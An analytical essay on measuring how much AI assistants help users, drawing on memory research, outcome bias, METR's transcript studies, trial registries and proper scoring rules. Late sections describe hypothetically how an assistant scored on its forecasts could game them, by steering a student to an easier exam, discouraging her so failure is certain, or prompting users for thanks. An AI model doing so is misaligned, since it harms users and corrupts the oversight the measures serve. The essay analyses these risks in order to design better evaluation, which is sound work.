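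Researchers who study phones and social media have often compared people's reports of their use with logs of that use. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, Parry and colleagues (2021) combined 106 results from such studies and found a moderate average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use. Logged use therefore explained only about 14% of the variation in people's answers (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

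The participants in Parry and colleagues' research had an easier task than METR's developers, because they only had to report what they had done. To say how many hours the assistant saved her, a student has to know how long she studied and estimate how long she would have needed without it. Parry and colleagues' results suggest that she could get even her study time wrong. A company can see from its logs how often she opened the assistant, but the logs may count time when the app was open and she wasn't using it.

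Self-reports can also agree well with records. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2026) gave 22 employees of the software company SAP short tasks, such as finding a bug or summarising a meeting. For some tasks, participants could use GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The researchers timed the tasks from screen recordings, and participants rated their workload after each one.

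Participants' workload ratings followed the same pattern as their recorded times. When they used only Copilot's chat or only the suggestions it inserted into their code, they finished faster and reported a lower workload than without Copilot. When they used both, neither measure differed reliably from the results without Copilot.

These ratings were easier to get right than METR's exit estimates because a task without Copilot took less than six minutes on average, and participants rated it immediately. They also rated only the task they had just done, and the researchers compared tasks with and without Copilot. But some agreement was likely anyway, because a difficult task takes longer and feels harder whether or not an assistant helps.

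The same employees kept a paper diary of their normal work on the days between the two test sessions. They recorded 445 tasks, 120 of them with AI. They rated themselves as more productive with AI but also reported a higher mental load. In the test sessions, Copilot had lowered their workload or made no difference. The researchers did not record the employees' screens on the diary days, so nobody can check the productivity ratings. The employees may also have used AI mainly for their harder tasks, which would explain the higher mental load even if AI did not cause it.

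A company could combine the strengths of the METR and SAP studies by switching off the assistant for randomly chosen problem sets and asking the student how many minutes each set took as soon as she finished it. The company could then calculate the time saved without asking her to guess. If she refused to work without the assistant, as many of METR's developers did, the company could switch at random between two assistants and compare them.

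For a student, though, time saved is a poor measure of help, because an assistant that solved the exercises for her would save her the most time and might teach her the least. The company would therefore also need to give her short tests to take without the assistant.

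## Transcripts shown to raters

Time records and tests can show that a student finished sooner or learned more, but somebody has to consider what the assistant wrote to judge whether its explanations were any good. A rater who relies on memory will have forgotten most of it after a few weeks. A transcript supplies the words but does not make the rater impartial, because people who know how things turned out judge the same record differently from people who don't.

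### How much people remember of a conversation

Psychologists who study memory for conversation usually record two people talking and later ask them to report everything they remember. They then count the "idea units" in the report, which are the smallest pieces of talk that carry information or feeling, each roughly one thought. In a review written for legal use, Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) estimate that people can recall 0 to 20% of a conversation in detail after delays of several minutes to several weeks. In one experiment they describe, by Stafford and Daly (1984), people talked for seven minutes and took a memory test five minutes later. They recalled the gist of 10% of the idea units on average, and scores among the 128 participants ranged from 0 to 40%.

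Stafford et al. (1987) also found that recall gets worse with longer delays. People recalled about 10% of a conversation straight after it and only 4% a month later, when their accounts contained more inferences and were less accurate.

Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin are more optimistic about accuracy. They conclude that people forget a great deal but rarely report things that were never said, even after a long delay, because they leave out details they are unsure of. One study they cite found errors in 7% of what people reported. In another, only 56% of the statements people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common errors were things they had read before the conversation and conclusions they had drawn themselves.

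People can't keep quiet in this way when they use a rating scale. The student has to choose a number from 1 to 5 whether she remembers 4% or 40% of what the assistant told her.

It would help to know whether a rater forgets the assistant's words faster than her own, but the studies disagree. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin conclude that people remember their own words better than their partner's, while Stafford et al. found the opposite. *Conversational memory employing cued and free recall* reports no difference when people recalled a conversation without help.

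The same study found that people recalled about five times as much when they had cues. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that other participants could even tell exact sentences from paraphrases. Much of a conversation therefore seems to stay in memory until a specific cue brings it back, and few cues are more specific than a transcript. But these experiments used conversations between people. The student reads the assistant's answers, perhaps more than once, and may remember more of them.

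### John Dean and the White House tapes

In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, testified to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate burglary. His opening statement was 245 pages long and described dozens of meetings. He had kept no diary, so he had gone through newspaper clippings and tried to recall what he had been doing when each story appeared. The committee later discovered that Nixon had secretly recorded conversations in the Oval Office. Neisser (1981), in *John Dean’s Memory*, compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with the transcripts.

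The first meeting was on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only seven people for the burglary. Dean testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, praised his work and said he was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, a minor figure. Dean also testified that he had warned Nixon the cover-up might unravel. According to the transcript, Nixon said none of these things at the start of the meeting, and Dean predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did compliment him later, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not remember the phrase. Neisser thought Dean had described the meeting as he wished it had gone.

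Close questioning did not correct these errors. When Senator Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact language, Dean at first admitted that he couldn't recall one of the remarks. As Baker went on, Dean became more specific and insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser suspected that the questioning had made Dean seem more credible overall. A company that asks users for details to support a delayed rating could get false details that are equally convincing.

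Dean did much better on the first hour of the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, when he delivered a report he had prepared. He remembered telling Nixon about a "cancer" on the presidency, though in his testimony he added a warning that it would kill the President. He barely mentioned the rest of the meeting, after Nixon's chief of staff joined them. He did remember Nixon saying he could find a million dollars for the blackmailers, but he placed the remark in a meeting eight days earlier.

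Yet Dean was right about the general situation. There was a cover-up, and Nixon knew about it. Neisser argued that Dean's memories of single episodes often represented a series of similar ones.

The student could likewise be right that the assistant usually explained things well, but cite as evidence a conversation that never took place. The transcript would disprove her example but not her overall judgment, so a company shouldn't throw out a delayed rating just because the rater's reason for it is wrong. She may also remember her own role as larger than it was, as Dean did. If she remembers spotting a mistake that the assistant corrected without her, she will give the assistant too little credit.

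Neisser's evidence comes from one witness, Dean, who had strong motives, and from the only two meetings for which Neisser had apparently unedited transcripts. Neisser also knew from the later trials that Dean had been right about the cover-up. Still, few comparisons involve conversations that mattered so much to the person remembering them.

### The same record with a different outcome

A transcript would have corrected Dean's wording, but it does not correct outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five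 years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they had read the same odds in both versions. Across seven pairs of cases, success raised the ratings by an average of 0.70 points.

This may understate the bias, because every student rated both versions of each case. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, and the two ratings were identical in 46% of pairs. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. Ratings of the two versions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment. Even at 0.77, the typical person who read that the operation succeeded gave a higher rating than about 78% of those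 who read that it failed.

Participants who said that outcomes should not count also showed the bias, at 0.64 standard deviations, though the confidence interval was wide (0.21 to 1.08). So telling raters to ignore the outcome is unlikely to eliminate the bias.

Knowing the outcome sways experts too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had anaesthetists judge cases that were identical except for the outcome, and the anaesthetists were less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. Like raters reading a transcript, they were judging a written record of somebody else's work.

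Baron and Hershey suggest that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A rater who knows that the student failed will notice that the plan gave only three days to probability, which a rater who knows that she passed may overlook. Hindsight bias can also make the failure look more predictable than it was. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch treat hindsight bias and outcome bias as independent effects. If they are, telling raters how likely each outcome was would reduce hindsight bias, but outcome bias would remain, as it did among Baron and Hershey's students.

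Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is still some reason to suspect a bad decision when the judge does not know everything the decision-maker knew. They ruled this out by giving their student participants all the relevant facts, but a transcript might not include them all. The assistant may have read lecture notes that the student uploaded and the log omits, in which case her failing the exam would be some evidence that it used them badly. Outcomes are also more informative across many similar cases, so two hundred failed exams would be much stronger evidence against a study plan than one.

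### Rating twice

Raters cannot ignore an outcome they know, so they have to give one rating before they learn it. A company could arrange this in four steps.

1. Someone independent of the assistant ends the transcript before the outcome and removes anything that reveals it, such as a message saying "I passed!"
2. A rater reads the transcript and answers: "Given what the assistant could have known, how good was its help?" Software stores the answer with the time and prevents changes.
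3. The company tells the rater the outcome.
4. The rater answers a second question: "Now that you know the result, how much did the assistant help?" The company reports both answers.

The first rating is about the quality of the advice, and the second is about how useful it turned out to be. Suppose a rater thinks two weeks on regression were excessive and gives the plan a 3, then learns that half of the exam was on regression and gives it a 4. The plan was partly lucky, and averaging the ratings would hide that. The 3 is more relevant to how the assistant will serve next year's students, who will sit a different exam, while the 4 is more relevant to whether this student benefited.

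The blind rating can miss errors that become clear only from their consequences. In Liang and colleagues' shopping simulation, a rater who read only the conversations could have believed the chatbot's false claims, as the simulated customers did, and might have given them a 5.

The difference between a rater's two answers does not accurately measure outcome bias, because the questions differ, some of the change may be justified, and raters may stay close to their first answer for consistency. To estimate the bias, the company could randomly assign other raters to learn the outcome before answering the first question. For example, if blind raters average 3.2 and informed raters 3.9, knowing the outcome has added 0.7 points on a question that it should hardly affect. This bias could distort comparisons between assistants, since informed raters would probably favour an assistant whose users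 happened to sit easier exams.

The student could read the transcript and give the first rating just before the exam, while she still remembers what she found difficult. Once she has her mark, only outsiders can rate the transcript blind, and they may not realize that an explanation they find clear was no use to her.

### 5,305 coding transcripts

When there are thousands of transcripts, people cannot read them all, and a language model has to do much of the judging. In February 2026 METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each person and day, it calculated

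time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

METR estimated the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-4o shorten long transcripts by summarising what the agent had done while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work.

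The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR checked the model's time estimates against 34 human estimates, 26 of them by staff judging their own transcripts. On average, the model came within a factor of two or three of the human estimate, and its estimate was usually higher. That is accurate enough to tell a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but not a factor of 3 from a factor of 5.

METR also asked several staff members, at the end of the day or the start of the next, how many times faster Claude Code had made the work they had just done with it. All their answers were below the figure calculated from their transcripts, and most fell outside its 90% confidence interval. In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, developers' estimates were more favourable to AI than the records were.

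METR lists several reasons why the model probably overestimated the time saved. METR had instructed it to count abandoned and failed work as zero, but it tended to treat a session as successful if the person closed it without complaining. It also judged each transcript separately, so its estimates missed cases where a session was a second attempt after a failure or where someone later undid the work.

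A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A developer spends half an hour with an agent on a task that would take her two hours by hand. The result is useless, and she closes the session without saying so. She starts again and finishes the task in another half hour. The model credits her with four hours of work in one hour, a factor of 4, when she has done two hours of work in that time, a factor of 2. If someone asks her that evening, she will probably remember the failed attempt.

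Specialisation also raises the factor, because METR's staff mostly do work they know well and so would need less time without AI than the experienced engineer the model used as a reference.

The model's estimates also did not account for the value of the tasks. In one session, a staff member typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The model estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, 196 times as long as the person had spent on it, but the person may well not have spent 13 hours on that comparison. When METR looked at eight pieces of one person's work, it found that the person would not have done 3.5 of them without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. METR therefore treats the factor as a rough upper limit on the gain in productivity. This does not explain why the staff gave lower figures, since METR had asked them about speed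 rather than value, although some may have discounted the less useful tasks anyway.

The staff's lower estimates may also be wrong. Like the developers in the 2025 trial, they had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and knowing about that trial may have made them more cautious. The measure of time with AI is also inaccurate, because it adds nothing when a person reads code for 20 minutes without typing but adds ten minutes for a single short message.

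Epoch AI, a research organisation, adapted the method to pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. It collected 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI had accepted into the public code of its coding agent, Codex, and had three models estimate how long each would have taken without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day. The total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% represents only about two of 101 contributor-days, so the third quarter of 2025 is a better starting point, with 0.7% of 422.

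Using accepted pull requests largely excludes abandoned sessions, because somebody had to approve the work. It doesn't establish how valuable the work was, and Epoch AI, too, calls its estimates an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Epoch AI did not measure how long the work took with AI, so it cannot calculate a time savings factor. Its three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR's check against human estimates does not apply to Epoch AI's estimates, because METR's model read transcripts and Epoch AI's models read code changes.

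### What a transcript leaves out

The developer who closed her session without commenting knew that the result was useless, but nothing in the transcript showed it. Users often don't write down what they think of an answer, so a rater has to guess what their silence means. METR's instructions to the model treated moving on to a new topic without complaint as a sign of success. This is usually reasonable for code, but a student who moves on may have either understood or given up.

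Her reasons for using an assistant can also be unclear from the transcript. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Yet among the 237 who also shared chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship. Someone can have such a conversation without companionship being their main reason for using chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a romantic scene may be part of a story. The histories therefore don't establish what these conversations meant to the users.

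Other transcripts, like the student's chat history, leave out whatever happened elsewhere. METR's transcripts covered only one tool, so they excluded other coding agents, ordinary chat and all work without AI. In METR's example, a researcher who codes at four times her normal speed for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive over the whole day.

Summaries leave out even more. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe a study that checked experienced investigators' "verbatim" notes against audio recordings of their interviews with children about possible abuse. The notes omitted 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the investigators said. Where the questions were missing, readers could not tell which answers the investigators had prompted.

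A summary of a chat can mislead in the same way. If the assistant asks "That's much clearer now, isn't it?" and the student types "yes", a summary may record that she found the explanation much clearer. Zhang and colleagues also used a model to summarise sessions before classifying them, and three people who checked the summaries agreed with the model 97% of the time on average. But they were checking whether the summaries captured the content, so a summary could pass and still leave out the leading question.

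The assistant being judged also wrote much of the log. Volpato and colleagues found that the chatbots in their transcripts consistently used personalised, positive and persuasive language, which seemed to encourage trust. The same language could also influence an outside rater. A model acting as rater may be even easier to influence if it treats "great, thanks" as a sign of success, because an assistant rewarded on its verdicts could learn to prompt users for thanks. Raters should therefore check some of the assistant's claims against another source. For example, if the assistant told the student that she had mastered hypothesis testing, raters can check that against her next set of exercises.

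### Whose transcripts raters get to see

Zhang and colleagues paid participants $4 to complete the survey and another $20 to share chat histories, and 21% of those who completed the survey shared some. Sharing required installing a browser extension and downloading files, which probably put off people less comfortable with computers. Participants also chose which conversations to share.

Zhang and colleagues used Heckman selection models to correct for differences between people who donated their chats and people who didn't. These models estimate how likely each person was to donate and adjust the results for unmeasured traits that may affect both donating and well-being. The correction depends on assumptions about those traits that the data can't fully test. It also doesn't account for chats that donors may have held back, such as their most embarrassing ones.

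In the full survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but this pattern did not appear in the analysis of chat histories donated by 237 people. The donors may have been unusual, or there may have been too few of them to show the pattern.

A company that already holds its users' logs does not need donations, but it needs permission to show the logs to raters, and users with sensitive conversations are likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found emotional and social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions. The conversations in which users disclosed most about themselves often dealt with emotional distress, and 18.0% mentioned suicidal thoughts. Even a study plan can reveal an illness or a failed year, and a log may mention other people who have not agreed to its being shared.

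Protecting privacy usually means changing the record. Zhang and colleagues had a model paraphrase every example they published. In Volpato and colleagues' study, software removed identifying details, a researcher searched for any that remained, and participants had ten days to ask for further deletions. METR excluded transcripts that contained confidential information. Each precaution is sensible, but raters can't check exact words against a paraphrase, and a deletion may remove the part that explains a rating. A company could instead let raters read the original on a secure computer without copying it, and have software mark every deletion so that raters know something is missing.

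### Full logs, excerpts and summaries

Having raters read every message is the safest choice, but it soon becomes impractical. The donors in Zhang and colleagues' study supplied 464,687 messages, or about 1,960 each. At ten seconds a message, a rater would need almost five and a half hours to read one donor's messages. The company can save time by choosing excerpts at random or by having someone independent of the assistant write a summary.

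| What raters read | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Contains every recorded message | Takes hours and exposes the most private material | Disputes and serious errors |
| Random excerpts | Give a fair picture of the average session | Usually miss rare errors and earlier attempts | Comparing assistants across many users |
| Independent summary | Covers a long period quickly | Depends on what the writer thought important | Background for reading excerpts |

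Random excerpts work best when software draws whole sessions, because a single message can look good or bad depending on what came before it. Neither the assistant nor the user should choose the sessions. If the student had 56 sessions and a rater reads five, the rater has only a 9% chance of seeing the one with the wrong formula. Over thousands of students, the raters would still see enough such errors to estimate how common they are. Drawing several consecutive sessions would also let them recognise a second attempt at the same problem, which METR's model could not do.

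Summaries are harder to trust. Somers (2023), in *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*, describes an experiment with 21 pairs of people in which one member of each pair wrote notes immediately after their conversation. The notes were 91% accurate but contained only 24% of the idea units. Someone who has the log open while writing should do better, but any short summary has to leave out most of the log. A writer who knows that the student failed may emphasize the plan's weaknesses, and outcome bias will then affect the ratings even if the raters never learn the result. The writer therefore has to work without knowing the outcome too, and someone else should compare a random part of each summary with the log.

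Asking the student to write the summaries would create another problem, because writing might strengthen her memory of what she records and so influence the delayed rating that the company wants to check against her notes. In the same experiment, the note-takers recalled 18% of the conversation a week later, compared with 13% for their partners. The note-takers recalled 46% of what they had written down and 9% of the rest, though part of that difference may arise because people write down what they would have remembered anyway.

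## Predictions registered before the outcome

A transcript might show that the assistant told the student "this plan should help a lot". No exam result could prove that sentence wrong, because it leaves open how much the plan should help, by when, and compared with what. "You have an 80% chance of passing on 12 March" can be compared with the university's record of whether she passed. If the company stored that prediction in January, nobody has to rely on her memory of it, which would be a poor substitute because people misremember even their own forecasts once they know what happened.

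### What an entry contains

| Part of the entry | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The student passes the university's main statistics exam | Almost any result seems to fit |
| Probability | 80% | A failure can always count as bad luck |
| Deadline | Exam on 12 March, results by 2 April | The assistant can say that success is still to come |
| Test | A mark of at least 50 | "Did well enough" takes the place of "passed" |
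| Who settles it | A clerk or program that reads the official mark | The assistant or a grateful user decides |
| Time stamp | 15 January, set by a server the assistant cannot change | Someone can write or edit the claim afterwards |

The entry also needs a rule for foreseeable complications, such as the student falling ill on the day. The assistant may have good reasons to change its forecast during the eight weeks, and a registry can allow this if it keeps the old version. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, archives earlier versions of its entries for this purpose. If the assistant lowers its forecast to 65% in week five, the company can score both forecasts.

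Comparing a registered prediction with the outcome tests the assistant's claim, so it checks a delayed rating only indirectly. Suppose an assistant tells each of a thousand students that they have an 80% chance of passing, 600 of them pass, and their average rating of the assistant is 4.6 out of 5. The students may have had good reasons to like the assistant. But the company now knows that the assistant's predictions were too optimistic, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

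### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for claims of this kind is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The 80% claim scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the student passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if she fails, where a lower score is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the probability it believes. Economists use such rules to pay experts for accurate forecasts, the problem that Waggoner (2017), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets*, sets out for students. To see why the Brier score is proper, let q be the real chance that the student passes and p the chance the assistant states. The expected score is

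q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The assistant's statement affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If the student's real chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.28 for stating 80%, and 0.40 for stating 100%.

The company needs to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, because scoring the plain gap would reward the assistant for exaggerating. If an event had a 60% chance of happening, stating 60% would have an expected score of 0.48, while stating 100% would have a better (lower) expected score of 0.40.

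A single pass can't show whether 80% was the right number, because a pass would happen 80% of the time if the assistant was right and 60% of the time if the student's real chance was 60%. The company wants to know whether the assistant is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its 80% claims come true. Ten claims are too few to tell, because if users' real chance of passing were 60%, eight or more of the ten would still pass about one time in six. With a hundred independent claims, between 72 and 88 users would nearly always pass if the assistant was calibrated, and 72 or more would rarely pass if their real chance was 60%.

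The results are not independent if all hundred students sit the same exam, because many of them will fail together if it is unusually hard. The company therefore needs claims about many exams as well as many students.

Raw scores can mislead when they are used to compare assistants. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, whatever the forecaster does, so an assistant whose users almost always pass will get low (better) scores by predicting that they very probably will. A fairer comparison uses similar students, or checks how far each assistant improves on a simple forecast such as last year's pass rate.

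### What happened when medicine registered its claims

Medical researchers have been registering trials on a large scale for about two decades. In 2005, a committee of leading medical editors made registering a trial before enrolling anyone a condition of publication, according to *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*. When they register, investigators state their primary outcome, which is the main result by which the trial will be judged, and their secondary outcomes.

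*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

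Kaplan and Irvin suspect that investigators used to measure many outcomes and present whichever had improved as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the main one improved significantly. If those investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far from the old rate.

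Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. About 60% of the trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Companies had sponsored nearly all of the later trials or supplied drugs for them, which should have made positive results more likely. Kaplan and Irvin doubted that good drugs had run out, because regulators had already approved the treatments. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing the trials.

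They make no causal claim, and the data would not support one. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so no analysis of these 55 trials can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so investigators may have registered some of them when they were well under way. Late registration would still have prevented investigators from changing the outcome unnoticed at the last moment, but it is a weaker check than registration before the first patient enrolled.

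### Someone has to compare

Registering an outcome does not guarantee that anyone reports it. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each of the 67 reports with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial, and counted a change as correct reporting if the article declared it.

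Fifty-eight trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies between their registered and reported outcomes. Investigators correctly reported 76% of their registered primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without saying that these were new. All five journals that published the trials had endorsed guidelines that forbid this.

The 87% figure overstates the problem for the main results, because a trial counted if even one secondary outcome was missing. About one trial in five left out a registered primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes altered a trial's conclusions. They cite a review in which eight earlier studies had examined this and found that the switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

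Other audits show that some registry entries can't be used for comparison. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* compares 559 published trials with their registry entries. Investigators had registered 92 of the trials after the study ended, given no clear primary outcome for 74, and never registered four. In a third of the remaining 389, the published article had changed at least one primary outcome. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* reports that primary outcomes in early COVID-19 research matched the registry in only 43% of journal articles and 25% of preprints.

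A registry does little if nobody compares the entry with the report, but comparing them was not enough either. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter they received. The checking also took one to seven hours per trial.

Journals could instead give the entry to an article's peer reviewers. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, and agreement between registered and published outcomes did not improve. Agreement was an estimated 6 percentage points lower when reviewers were given the entry, with a confidence interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. Although 13 prominent journals took part, the interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement. Still, it would be unwise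 to assume that people will act on an entry just because they have it.

A registry for an AI assistant could avoid some of the work of checking a medical article, where someone has to decide whether two differently worded outcomes are the same. Software can check whether a mark is at least 50 and publish every result without asking the company. Someone would still have to make the difficult decisions earlier, when writing the claims.

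### Claims that escape the test

An assistant that has to register claims can choose ones that are nearly certain. For example, "A 95% chance that you open the plan at least once" will probably earn a good score, but the student learns nothing about her exam from it. The company can prevent this by writing the claims itself and having the assistant supply only the numbers. It could, for instance, require a forecast of every student's mark.

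The choice of which cases to register matters as much as the wording of the forecasts. An assistant could register forecasts for confident students and none for struggling ones. People do something similar even when they don't mean to deceive. In the second METR trial, where many developers held back tasks, one said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This kind of selection can make the entries misleading as a whole even if each one is honest. A company should therefore require an entry for every user, or for users whom separate software picks at random.

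Outcomes can also be missing. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and METR reports that one developer finished none of those tasks. Students may likewise drop out or not report a bad mark. The reported results will then look too good, as delayed ratings can when disappointed users don't answer. The entry should state in advance how to count students whose results are missing. Treating a withdrawal as a failure is harsh, but it removes any advantage in persuading weak students to withdraw.

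### The path not taken

Even a complete set of results leaves out how the student would have done without the plan. The assistant could register two forecasts, 80% with the plan and 65% without it. But the student will either follow the plan or not, so only one of the forecasts can ever be scored.

Comparing groups of students makes such claims testable. The company could register the prediction "the pass rate will be 15 percentage points higher for students with the plan", give the plan to a randomly chosen half of the students, and compare the two halves' pass rates. Registering the size of the effect in advance stops anyone from deciding later that they had expected three points.

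Social scientists already collect forecasts of this kind on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where people predict the results of studies. The site lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, of which 66 had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, but their average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were only slightly more accurate than other people.

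If the same is true of forecasts about AI assistance, a company should expect less than the promised 15 points, but could still use the forecasts to decide which of several plans to test first. An assistant forecasting its own usefulness also has a stake in the study, unlike many of the platform's forecasters.

In METR's late-2025 trial, developers forecast in advance how long tasks would take with and without AI. An informal reanalysis of the published data tested whether AI saved more time where they had expected it to. AI cut the time by an estimated 12% on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others.

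That suggests the forecasts contained some information, but the evidence is weak. The analyst first tried the plain difference between the two forecasts, got odd results, and then chose a cut-off that tended to produce a larger contrast. The reanalysis did not estimate how uncertain the figures were. Developers could also save an hour only on longer tasks, so the split may partly have separated long tasks from short ones. Although the developers made their forecasts in advance, the analyst chose the method afterwards, with the same freedom that medical investigators had before they registered their outcomes.

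The medical registries and the prediction platform do not collect the claims AI assistants make to their users. These audits and forecasting studies do not describe any deployed registry that does, nor do the theoretical papers on scoring such claims. Any assessment of how well one would work therefore rests mostly on argument, and the most serious objection is that the assistant can influence the outcome it predicts.

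### The easier exam

The assistant advises the student while the company waits for the result, so it can improve its score by helping her learn or, more quickly, by persuading her to take an easier exam. Suppose she has a 60% chance of passing the main statistics exam and a 95% chance of passing an easier one. If the assistant persuades her to switch and forecasts 95%, its expected Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.0475 (lower is better). Its help is no better than before, and she may later find that her degree required the harder exam.

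| What the assistant does | Stated chance | Real chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts honestly | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Exaggerates | 80% | 60% | 0.28 |
| Registers 60%, then moves her to the easier exam | 60% | 95% | 0.17 |
| Moves her to the easier exam and forecasts 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Discourages her until she will almost certainly fail | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Warns her that she will probably fail, so that she works harder | 40% | 80% | 0.32 |

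The third row assumes a loosely worded claim, such as "passes her statistics exam", which passing the easier exam would also satisfy. The last two rows are the most worrying. Ruining the student's chances scores just as well as moving her to an exam she can hardly fail, because both make the result easy to predict. The useful warning gets the worst score in the table because the student heeds it, which makes the forecast wrong.

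Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that every strictly proper scoring rule gives a better expected score when the outcome is more predictable. A forecaster who can influence the outcome therefore has a reason to make it more certain, whether by causing the event or by preventing it.

None of this means that today's assistants steer people to make their predictions come true. Hudson lists several ways the tendency could arise unintentionally. For example, developers might train a model only on past events, which it couldn't change, and then deploy it where it can influence the events it predicts. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

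### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

An assistant may change the result by announcing a forecast. A student who hears "80%" may study with more confidence, or may relax. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case mathematically. In the paper, f(p) is the real chance of the event after the forecaster has announced p, and a forecast counts as honest if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it.

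Suppose the student's chance is 60% if she hears 60%, and every ten points of extra confidence from the assistant add three points to her real chance:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6)

The assistant is honest only if it forecasts 60%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. But a forecast of 67.5% gives the best expected score, which is slightly better at 0.238, even though her real chance is then about 62% and the assistant overstates it by five points. If every ten points of confidence added five points to her chance, the best-scoring forecast would be 100%, although her real chance would then be only 80%.

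Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem, not only the Brier score. For each rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, an honest forecast between 0 and 100% almost never gets the best score.

For the Brier score and two possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. The error in the first example reaches this limit, which is 0.3 × 17.5 points, or about five points. An announcement that hardly affects the student's work therefore causes little error.

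For claims with two outcomes, such as pass or fail, Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a company can choose a better scoring rule if it knows an upper limit on how much a forecast can influence the outcome. Under such a rule, the highest-scoring forecasts are as close to honest as the company likes. But the rule makes accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They point out that a model trained on one could be much worse at forecasting chances near 50% than near 67%.

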